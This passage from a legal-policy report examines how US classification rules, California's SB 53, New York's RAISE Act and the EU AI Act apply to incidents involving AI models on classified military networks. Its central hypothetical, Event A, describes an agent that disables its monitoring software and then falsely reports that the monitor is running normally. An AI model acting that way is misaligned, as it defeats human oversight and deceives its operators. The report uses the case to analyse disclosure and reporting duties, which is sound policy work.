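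Some people must also submit their writing for prepublication review. Those with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign an additional agreement to do so, and agencies have their own rules. The Justice Department's rules (*28 C.F.R. 17 Prepublication Clearance*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) also cover contractor staff entrusted with the department's classified information. An AI researcher who had seen the log from Event A and later wrote a general paper on agents that disable monitors might have to submit the paper before publishing it. If the reviewers cut a passage, the researcher could not use the challenge procedure described above, because Obama's order excludes documents submitted for prepublication review.

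Criminal law backs all these rules, mainly through section 793 of title 18 of the US Code, part of the Espionage Act of 1917. Anyone who wilfully passes information "relating to the national defense" to a person not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison. The information need not be marked classified, and the statute has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Section 798 separately protects classified information about codes and intercepted communications, which would matter to a company whose model the NSA used.

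A company that made an honest mistake in redacting a report would not have acted "wilfully", though another part of section 793 covers gross negligence. The company would probably worry more about losing its clearance, and therefore its classified contracts, than about prosecution.

### Why a promise of confidentiality is not enough

Before a developer can share classified information with a regulator or an outside auditor, the recipient needs a clearance, a need to know and a nondisclosure agreement with the government. Sharing it in confidence, as AI companies do with trade secrets, is not enough, because a confidentiality agreement between an auditor and an AI company provides none of the three.

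A developer can't send classified details of an incident to the state official who handles AI incident reports, even if that official holds a Top Secret clearance. Under the eCFR, the developer may share them with cleared employees, subcontractors and affiliated companies that need them for the contract. It needs permission from the agency that controls the information to share them even with another federal agency. The military has more freedom, because the order allows an agency to pass classified information to state governments if the recipients meet the conditions for access. A state regulator would therefore do better to ask the Pentagon than the developer, although the Pentagon may refuse.

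A contractor may share classified information with a cleared subcontractor when this is essential to the work. If the contract required an independent safety evaluation, an organisation like METR could obtain the necessary clearances and investigate Event A as a subcontractor. It could then report its classified findings to the agency and the developer, but not to the public. Disclosure to a foreign body such as the UK AI Security Institute would also have to be specified in the contract and authorised in writing.

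The same limits apply within the company, where cleared employees may receive classified details only for tasks essential to the classified contract. Fixing the model that the military uses clearly qualifies. Fixing the public version is a less clear case, even if it has the same fault and a hundred million users. A sensible agency would presumably define the task broadly enough to include that fix, but the regulation does not require it to.

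Classification rules would also complicate litigation. If a state fined a developer for failing to report Event A, the company could not show classified evidence to lawyers it had hired solely for the case unless the agency specifically authorised it. It could give the evidence to the court only on instructions from the agency or the government's lawyers. A state's civil case would therefore depend on the agency's cooperation. Defendants in federal criminal cases may gain access to classified evidence under a separate statute, the Classified Information Procedures Act, according to the eCFR.

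In an emergency, an agency head can authorise disclosure to people who would not otherwise be eligible, if necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The exception would cover a model attacking a hospital's network from inside a military system. The agency must share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and the information remains classified afterwards. Event A would be hard to fit into this exception because nobody is hurt and the agent has presumably been switched off.

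### Event A, fact by fact

To see how much of an incident could become public, suppose Event A happened as follows. An agent was sorting intercepted messages for a regional military command. Its account had permission to stop other programs, including the software that monitored the agent. The monitor kept interrupting the agent's work, so the agent stopped it and then wrote a status report saying the monitor was running normally.

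The facts about the mission would certainly stay secret, because the intercepts reveal an intelligence activity and the command's name shows who was interested in it. Other developers have little need to know either fact.

The system's configuration is harder to separate from the lesson of an incident. An enemy could exploit an account that can switch off monitoring, so the military has good reason to hide this weakness, at least until it has fixed every network with the same setup. But researchers would draw different conclusions about an agent that used a permission someone had carelessly left open and an agent that broke through a safeguard. They could learn which had happened from a general statement that the agent "already had the necessary permission", which would not identify the network or the account.

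The agent's behaviour is the best candidate for release. Saying that it removed an obstacle and lied about it reveals almost nothing about the intercepts, and the same model might behave this way in an accountancy firm. But the evidence is in a Secret log, so any summary initially carries the log's markings. An agency could solve this by adding an entry to its classification guide that treats general descriptions of model behaviour as unclassified. Officials might object that the behaviour is itself a vulnerability, because an enemy who knew that interruptions provoke the agent could try to cause some. This objection would be much stronger if the trigger were specific, such as a particular phrase in an intercepted message.

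The fact that an incident occurred may not itself be classified. The Pentagon has announced which companies have agreements for its classified networks, so a company could often say that one of its models disabled a monitor somewhere in a government deployment without revealing anything classified. The company would still need approval to publish that statement, because it is information about a classified contract and falls outside the listed exceptions. If the customer were an intelligence agency whose use of the model was secret, even the fact that an incident had occurred could be classified.

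With the agency's agreement, the developer could disclose, for example, that an AI agent with permission to stop other software disabled a monitor that was interrupting its task, then falsely reported that the monitor was running. Another company could test for this behavior the same day. Without the agency's agreement, the developer could say little more than that it had a contract.

### Finding the same flaw on an unclassified copy

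The developer may be able to disclose the problem without asking permission. It has its own copy of the commercial model, and if agents built on that copy also disable monitors, the developer can describe what happened on its own servers without mentioning the military.

Under the eCFR, information that a contractor originates outside the performance of a classified contract is eligible for classification only if it meets two requirements. It must incorporate classified information that the contractor previously had access to, and it must be at least partly owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. The results of a company-funded test of a commercial model on invented office tasks would ordinarily meet neither requirement, so they would not be eligible for classification.

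What the company can disclose depends largely on how it knew what to test. If its safety team found the flaw during routine work, without having heard of Event A, the government would have no obvious basis under classification rules for objecting to a paper about the flaw. The company should be in nearly the same position if the agency gave it an unclassified tip, such as a suggestion to check whether agents interfere with monitoring software. But it would have to leave the tip out of the paper, because the tip is information about the contract.

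The rules are less clear when a cleared researcher reads the Secret log and then builds a test based on it. If the test copies the log with the names changed, the researcher has probably generated classified information "in new form". If the test keeps only the idea that interruptions provoke the agent, the researcher can reasonably argue that it contains nothing classified, but an official might disagree. The work may also count as performance of the classified contract, in which case the favourable paragraph would not apply. That is more likely if the researcher is one of the cleared staff assigned to support the system, as some of OpenAI's are.

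A company that believes its results may be classified must protect them, mark them as awaiting a decision and send them to the interested agency. Under Obama's order, the agency has 30 days to decide. This is quicker than a formal challenge, but it gives an official the chance to classify research that the company might have been entitled to publish. To reduce that risk, the company could have cleared staff write a one-sentence description of the incident and get the agency to confirm that the description is unclassified. Researchers who have never seen the log would then design the tests.

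Models built for the government are a harder case. The government could argue that a flaw found only in Claude Gov concerns something produced for it. Anthropic could answer that it trained the model and owns the weights. The order doesn't settle this dispute. If commercial Claude had the same flaw, Anthropic could avoid the dispute by testing the commercial model instead.

Classified information stays classified after it leaks in the press, and contractors must continue to protect it until the contracting agency tells them otherwise. If a newspaper published an accurate account of Event A, the developer's cleared staff could not confirm it. The company could still publish tests of its commercial model that week, but it would need to be careful about the timing because readers might take the tests as confirmation.

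### Can harmless facts add up to a secret?

Security officials worry about that kind of inference because an enemy who collects enough individually harmless disclosures may learn something that the government would have classified. Obama's order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items, but only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the normal standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal.

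A single notice of an incident involving an agent and a monitor would add little to what an enemy could already work out. Anyone can read a developer's published safety tests, look up which companies supply the military, and guess that the military's models have similar faults. But if a developer regularly issued notices with dates, model versions and types of task, a foreign intelligence service could match incidents to known operations and work out which models a command uses and which of its safeguards fail most often.

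The Pentagon recently used this argument to restrict unclassified reports. On 30 July 2026, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons are ready for combat, removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Department said adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The claim is plausible because a language model can read 25 years of test reports in minutes.

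The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files themselves were still on the Department's website on 17 August, and then posted its own copies. Federal law requires the testing office to give Congress an annual report that is unclassified and free of dissemination controls, and another statute requires the Department to make its reports to Congress available to the public. POGO therefore thinks the removal was probably illegal.

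Critics also suspected the Department's motives, since it had already cut the testing office's authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that public reports help ensure "critical deficiencies are fixed" before service members get hurt (quoted in Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Publicising AI incidents likewise puts pressure on suppliers to fix dangerous products, but it also helps anyone who wants to exploit the faults.

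The Department did not need to classify the test reports to remove them. It has an intermediate label, "controlled unclassified information", for material that is sensitive but not secret. In 2026 it used this label to block an entire report on the F-35 fighter by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026), the auditors told Bloomberg that this had not happened to any of their reviews of the aircraft in two decades. Over the summer the Pentagon also asked Congress to exempt everything with this label from the Freedom of Information Act. Harper argues in *Pentagon tries to hide its unclassified records* that the exemption could last indefinitely and would also override state public-records laws. For now, the label alone is not enough to withhold a record. If Congress agreed to the exemption, an agency could use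 the label to keep an AI incident report from the public even if the report had been carefully written to contain nothing classified.

The compilation rule is narrower than the Department's argument about the test reports. A compilation has to meet all the ordinary conditions for classification, including government ownership or control, so the rule doesn't obviously cover a collection of a company's own tests on its own model. For notices about classified deployments, the developer and the agency could make inference harder by leaving out the date, the customer and the model version, or by publishing notices in batches once or twice a year. Researchers would then have less detail, and might be unable to tell, for instance, whether three notices about disabled monitors described three incidents or one.

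## Do California's and New York's reporting laws reach classified deployments?

California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain AI incidents to the state. Illinois has too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank AEI. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law exempts models sold to the military or the intelligence agencies, and neither mentions classified information, so a developer whose model fails on a Secret network could owe a report to a state official. This would rarely happen, though, because the laws' definitions of a reportable incident leave out most of what could go wrong on a classified network. When an incident does qualify, federal law limits what the developer can send.

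### Who must report to California, and how quickly

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires only frontier developers to report incidents, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a developer can't avoid the law by adapting a commercial model for the government and treating the result as a new, smaller one. For incidents involving Claude, the law doesn't require reports from Palantir, the cloud host or the military unit using the model, even though they are the most likely to hold the logs.

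Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The law does not define that word, and its reporting provisions do not require a developer to obtain logs from its customers. If Claude failed on a network that Anthropic cannot see, the 15 days might never begin.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an "appropriate" authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The authority does not have to be a California agency. For a failure on a military network, it might well be the FBI or the Pentagon, and a developer with a secure channel to either could meet the deadline without disclosing classified information to an uncleared official.

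It is less clear whether the developer would still have to report the incident to California within 15 days. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which could mean that the urgent notice replaces the ordinary report or only that the notice comes first. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, because California could hardly monitor incidents that developers reported only to someone else.

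The 24-hour rule also does not cover a theft of model weights that threatens lives but has not yet hurt anyone. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights qualifies as one only after someone has been hurt.

Only California's attorney general can sue over a missed report, and only a "large" developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, faces the civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with a $200 million Pentagon contract or a prison term for wilfully disclosing defence secrets. A company whose lawyers thought that state and federal law conflicted would therefore have a strong incentive not to report.

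### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 limits the duty to four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

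"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

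The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This exclusion narrows the provisions on catastrophic harm and deception, which depend on that term, but not the provisions on model weights and loss of control, which never use it. If an AI agent managing the power supply at a secret military facility ignored a command to stop and a technician died as a result, the death would be a critical safety incident even though the military's use of the agent was lawful.

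The scope of the exclusion depends on what counts as the government's activity. Suppose a military model, with nobody supervising it, mistakenly attacks a civilian power grid and causes $2 billion of damage. On a broad reading, the Pentagon was lawfully operating the system, so California is not owed a report. On a narrow reading, the exclusion covers only what the government set out to do, so it doesn't cover an attack that nobody ordered. The narrow reading seems better, because the exclusion is for risks "from" lawful activity and this risk came from the model's malfunction. But the broad reading has a sensible purpose, since legislators may have wanted to keep state officials from judging military operations.

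If the legal opinion that authorised an operation is classified, California's attorney general might be unable to tell whether the operation was "lawful" and therefore whether the exclusion applies.

The deception provision is narrow in another way, which matters more for classified systems. It covers deception "against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's own controls. The legislature could have included the developer's customers, as it did when it defined catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". On a network where the government runs the monitoring, an agent would need to deceive government staff, which the provision does not cover.

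### What a report would reveal

A report must include four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. None of these requires the developer to name the customer, the network or the mission. For the technician's death, the developer might only need to write that a model running equipment for a customer ignored a stop command and that a person died as a result. The date could be the most sensitive item, since it might link the report to a known accident.

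Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to an online portal where developers and members of the public can file them confidentially. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may forward them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to national security.

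These protections suit trade secrets better than classified information, which uncleared state officials cannot lawfully receive however carefully they guard it. SB 53 restricts reports about companies' internal use of models to staff with a "specific need to know", but a state agency can't use that standard to clear its own staff for federal secrets.

SB 53 also lets developers redact information to protect national security, but only from documents they must publish, such as safety frameworks and the transparency reports that accompany new models, and not from incident reports. The legislature may have assumed that incident reports needed no redaction because they are confidential. A developer reporting a classified incident would still have to leave out the classified information, and would have to rely on federal law rather than SB 53 to justify the omission.

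Even a report with no secrets in it could breach a contract that includes the Pentagon's standard disclosure clause, unless the developer got written approval first.

### Does a secrecy clause cancel the duty?

Section 5(d) of SB 53 makes the act inapplicable "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal entity. Whether an ordinary secrecy clause creates a strict conflict is probably the most important open question about how SB 53 applies to classified work.

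A developer would argue that it cannot obey both SB 53, which requires it to send a report within 15 days, and its contract, which forbids it to send one. California could reply that the contract only requires it to get permission, so there is no conflict until the developer has asked and the contracting officer has refused. The word "strictly" favours California. So does "to the extent", which suggests that a developer barred from describing a mission must still report whatever the contract lets it disclose. Another part of section 5 requires courts to construe the act liberally. California's argument seems stronger, but a court could disagree.

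Timing makes California's position harder to apply. The Pentagon's standard clause requires a contractor to request approval at least ten business days (two weeks) before the proposed release. A developer would therefore have to ask within about a day of discovering the incident to have a chance of meeting the state deadline. A contracting officer could make the developer late just by taking the usual time to answer.

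Section 5(d) is also limited to contracts between the federal government and a frontier developer, and much of Anthropic's classified work went through Palantir. If Palantir passed the Pentagon's secrecy terms on to Anthropic in a subcontract, the conflicting terms would be in a contract between two companies. On a literal reading, section 5(d) would not excuse Anthropic, which would have to rely on federal law instead.

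The exemption may be too generous for direct contracts, because it doesn't require the conflicting term to have a security purpose. An agency and a developer could agree that the developer will report no incidents of any kind to a state, and that agreement would seem to create the strict conflict that section 5(d) describes. The attorney general might struggle to notice or challenge the agreement if the agency withheld the relevant part of the contract, as the government did with the oversight section of OpenAI's contract.

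Section 5(e) makes the act inapplicable to the extent that federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. The Constitution would have the same effect without section 5(e), but the wording is useful because it implies that if federal law removes part of a developer's duty, the rest survives.

SB 53 also protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and it may not retaliate against them if they do. Classified information should not go to the state attorney general, though a properly cleared federal authority could be an appropriate recipient. Because SB 53 is a state law restricting what employers may forbid, it does not loosen a cleared engineer's nondisclosure agreement with the government.

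### Replacing the state report with a federal one

One provision of SB 53 could suit classified incidents better. It says Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rule. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal standard does not have to require any report to California.

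A developer that wants to use the substitute declares its intent to Cal OES. From then on, it complies with the state's reporting rule by meeting the federal standard, and breaking the federal standard becomes a violation of state law. If the federal standard becomes too weak, Cal OES has to withdraw the designation.

If a federal rule required developers to report incidents on classified networks to a cleared office in Washington, a developer could send that office the complete log. California could accept this as compliance with its own reporting law, even though no state official would see the log. The state could not lawfully have received the classified information anyway. But its attorney general would have trouble proving that a developer had broken the federal rule, because the evidence would be classified. Whether California could accept reporting under any of the bills now before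 Congress depends on their final wording.

A "guidance document" can qualify, as can a binding law. Cal OES could therefore, in principle, designate a voluntary federal standard, and California law would then require any developer that chose that standard to comply with it.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and they introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. The amendments were law by the end of March. The amended act closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws define a critical safety incident and a catastrophic risk the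 same way, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity, and both require the same four items in a report.

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. This trigger is clearer than California's "discovering" and would make it harder for a developer to postpone a report until it had finished investigating. A company that was told informally that its model had killed someone on a classified network could have a reasonable belief without seeing a log. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

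Reports go to a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two statutes by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The comparison also notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

RAISE exempts universities doing academic research and the Empire AI consortium, but not federal contractors. It has no counterpart to section 5(d), so a developer could not cite a clause in the state law that gives its contract priority. RAISE requires a report within 72 hours, while a Pentagon contractor must give ten business days' notice to get approval, so a contractor following the standard procedure could not ordinarily meet both requirements. Federal law would still override RAISE where the two actually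 conflict, whether or not RAISE contains a clause to that effect.

RAISE is also limited geographically to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A commercial model that New Yorkers use is covered, and its developer seems to have a duty to report incidents "pertaining to" it even when they occur on a classified server in Virginia. But a version built only for the government might never run in New York, and state officials could not easily check, because the locations of classified servers can be secret. SB 53's text has no such limit, so the law may apply outside California, according to Morrison Foerster.

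New York's office may also designate an equivalent federal standard, but unlike in California, a developer that uses it must send the state a copy of each federal report when it sends the original. A developer cannot send the state a classified report, so unless New York accepts an unclassified version, the federal standard is unavailable for the incidents where a developer would need it most. The office has broad power to make rules, so it could address this before a classified case arises.

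According to Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, a report on a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". An integrator could easily be such a third party. The amended article does not include that sentence, but nothing in it prevents a developer from admitting what it does not know, and the developer can file an amended report later.

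### How far can a state regulate a federal contractor?

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and courts have drawn two sets of limits from this.

The first, intergovernmental immunity, stops a state from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or the companies it deals with. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made workers' compensation easier to obtain for employees of federal contractors at the Hanford nuclear site, because the law singled out those contractors. SB 53 and RAISE, by contrast, impose the same duty whether the customer is private or federal and, if anything, treat federal work more leniently.

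A neutral state law can bind a federal contractor even when it inconveniences the federal government. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let the state require liquor suppliers to report what they shipped to military bases in the state. The case is a helpful precedent for a state reporting law, but it didn't involve classified information.

Pre-emption, the other limit, applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. A state order to hand over classified details would fail, because the company would have to break federal law to comply. The outcome is less certain for unclassified information that a contract restricts. A developer would argue that federal procurement rules authorise the restriction and therefore override state law. The state would argue that a private company's promise to a federal agency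 is not federal law.

RAISE's registration rule is more open to legal challenge than its reporting rule. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement about its ownership and paid a share of the office's costs. This resembles a licensing requirement, and in *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that a state could not require a licence from a contractor building at an Air Force base, since that would give the state a second say over whom the federal government could hire. New York could argue that its rule is different because it collects information and a fee without judging whether a developer is fit to work. But if the state tried to stop an unregistered developer from running a model on a military network in New York, the developer would have a strong defence.

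The closest precedent involving a secret programme concerns telephone companies. In 2006, after the press reported that carriers had given the NSA their customers' call records, officials in several states tried to make the companies answer questions about it, and the Justice Department sued to stop them. In 2007 a federal judge in California declined to hold that the Constitution barred the states' inquiries outright. Congress ended the dispute in 2008 with a law that forbids states to investigate a communications provider's alleged help to the intelligence agencies or to require its disclosure. The law's definition of a provider includes companies that offer remote computing, so an AI company whose model served the NSA might argue that the law already protects it from a state reporting duty. That argument is untested, and it would not cover work for a military customer outside the intelligence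 agencies.

*State Regulation of Federal Contractors* (Rubenstein, 2020) uses student loans to examine three unresolved puzzles in this area of law. Private companies service more than $1 trillion of federal student debt under contract. They have allegedly abused borrowers, but the federal government has seldom held them accountable, so several states have passed their own protections. California could claim a similar interest in military AI if the Pentagon failed to police its suppliers. But its case would be weaker, because borrowers can show a state official their own loan statements, while the evidence of a failure on a classified network belongs to the federal government.

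### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

The Trump administration has been trying to limit state AI laws. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a White House executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. In March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt the state laws, according to Cooley.

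An executive order can direct government lawyers to sue and agencies to withhold some money, but it cannot repeal a state statute. The administration needs Congress or a court to do that. SB 53 was still in operation in November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues (2026) published *Trust but Verify* for the Carnegie Endowment, with detailed advice on how California should implement the law. Under SB 53, companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check the claims, but California could do little of that checking in a classified deployment.

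If Congress pre-empted these laws without creating a federal reporting duty, developers would be free of the state duty for their public products as well as their classified ones.

In California, by contrast, the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, recommends wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and the power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are not law. A wider definition of an incident could bring more classified incidents under the state's rules, but the same obstacles to reporting them would remain. The shutdown power would create a much more serious conflict, because a state that ordered a developer to shut down a model during a military operation would come close to regulating the military itself. Anthropic, at least, could not have complied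 with such an order, because it had no way to switch off the models it had delivered.

### Has anyone filed a report?

No report to Cal OES appears to be publicly known, for classified or ordinary deployments. Developers may still have filed some, since the reports are confidential and SB 53 does not require Cal OES to announce them.

In the best-known AI incident of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The intrusion caused no death, bodily injury or catastrophe on SB 53's scale, so only the law's deception provision could have applied. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, blamed the outcome on Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill and signed this narrower one.

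OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the incident, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. The state has meanwhile used other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November, he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain far more than the four items in an incident report, but for a classified incident it would be subject to the same federal secrecy rules, and the attorney general would first have to know that there was something to investigate.

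Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first summary is due a year later. Both states must anonymise and combine the data, and leave out anything that would compromise national security or that federal law prohibits them from releasing. If a summary listed no incidents in military systems, readers could not tell whether there had been none, whether developers had not reported them, or whether officials had removed them.

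### The four events under both laws

New York copied California's definition, so the answers for Events A to D are nearly the same in both states. The New York answers apply only from January 2027 and only to models with the necessary connection to the state.

Event A, in which an agent disables its monitor and hides this, is probably not reportable, although it looks as if it should be. If the government ran the monitor and the agent deceived only government operators, it is fairly clear from the text that neither law applies. That could change if the monitor belonged to the developer. OpenAI says it controls the safeguards around its models on classified networks and has cleared staff working on the system, so an agent that deceived those staff to get past the safeguards would meet the first part of the test. Claude Gov is a less clear case. Its monitor's risk scores are hidden from Anthropic,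 and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that still counts as the developer's monitoring.

Even then, the deception would have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might argue that an agent sorting intercepted messages was very unlikely to kill 50 people, and that any risk came from a lawful federal activity. California could answer that the behaviour shows something about the model itself, which thousands of companies with no ties to the government also use. This is a good argument if the commercial model behaves the same way, but a court might want evidence that it does.

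The 60 deaths in Event B exceed the threshold for a catastrophic risk, but the other conditions are hard to meet. The model did not help to build a weapon of mass destruction or evade anyone's control. Officers reviewed its nomination before approving the strike, so there was meaningful human oversight unless that review was a formality. The case for reporting would be stronger if the officers had approved hundreds of nominations an hour without looking at them, but neither statute defines "meaningful". A person who honestly misidentified a target would also not normally be guilty of murder, and the government would add that the strike was a lawful activity. The provision on loss of control does not apply, because a mistaken answer is not a loss of control. Secrecy has little to do with this result, since a hospital's AI system that gave fatal advice to 60 patients could fall outside the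 definition for much the same reasons if doctors had reviewed the advice.

Event C, illegal surveillance by an authorised official, falls outside both laws because nobody has died, the model has worked as designed, and surveillance is not among the kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk under them. The exclusion for lawful federal activity doesn't apply, since the surveillance is illegal. The developer would owe neither state a report even if it knew every detail and none of it was classified.

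Event D, the theft of a model's weights, is not reportable under either law until someone is hurt. The weights' high value doesn't change this, because property damage counts towards a catastrophic risk only if it arises from certain conduct by the model, and here a person stole the weights.

If the thief later used the weights to attack a hospital and a patient died, the theft would become a critical safety incident. The federal-activity exclusion would not apply, even though the weights came from a government server. The developer would have to report the incident to California and, if the model had a connection to New York, to that state as well. It could plausibly write both reports without mentioning anything secret, but it would first need to learn that the weights used in the attack were its own and had come from a classified server, and neither state's law requires the Pentagon to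 tell it.

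## Do European reporting rules reach classified deployments?

The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm than California's or New York's law, but its military exclusion is much broader. A developer would probably not have to report an incident in a system that armed forces used only for their own purposes. The rule is less clear for general-purpose models, because the exclusion mentions only AI "systems", and the same model can run in both a ministry's targeting software and a German bank's chatbot.

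### The military exclusion

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as someone sells, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to Article 2(3) in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes. The exclusion covers armies and companies alike, whether or not anyone has modified the system. The article also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

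Whether the Act applies depends on the system's purpose, not on whether it is classified. For example, the Act would apply if a police force ran a model on a classified network to investigate burglaries, while an army's logistics software would be outside its scope even if unclassified.

*Recital 24*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the reasoning. Recitals are the Act's introductory paragraphs, which help courts interpret its binding articles. EU legislators thought public international law was a more appropriate framework for military AI. Under the recital, the provider of a system sold for both military and civilian purposes (usually the company that developed it) must comply with the Act, but the armed forces' own use of the system is excluded. Military use is also excluded when an army adopts a system sold for civilian purposes.

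Some scholars doubt that the exclusion will survive intact. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that it conflicts with earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. In two 2020 judgments, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when governments made telephone companies retain or hand over data, even for national security. The court distinguished the state's own activities from duties the state imposed on private companies. An AI developer could be in a similar position, but the AI Act excludes military systems "regardless of the type of entity" involved, apparently to rule out that argument.

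### Two reporting duties

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

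A single death is enough to meet the definition. Because the link between the model's output and the harm can be indirect, an event can still meet it when a human decision came between the two.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occurred. High-risk systems include those used in policing, border control and hiring, but the Act's list does not mention weapons or military intelligence. Providers generally have 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports on some systems whose provider also developed the underlying model go instead to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

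The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the Omnibus, the rules that decide which systems are high-risk now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73 itself, so the reporting duty has formally applied since August 2026. But until the classification rules start, it is hard to see which systems the duty could cover.

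Article 55 matters more to frontier developers. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. These providers must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models that were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large developer could be fined far more than California's $1 million.

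A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission published a separate form for these models in November 2025, and the form follows the Code of Practice described below.

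### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides deadlines in a voluntary standard that developers can use to show they comply with the Act.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
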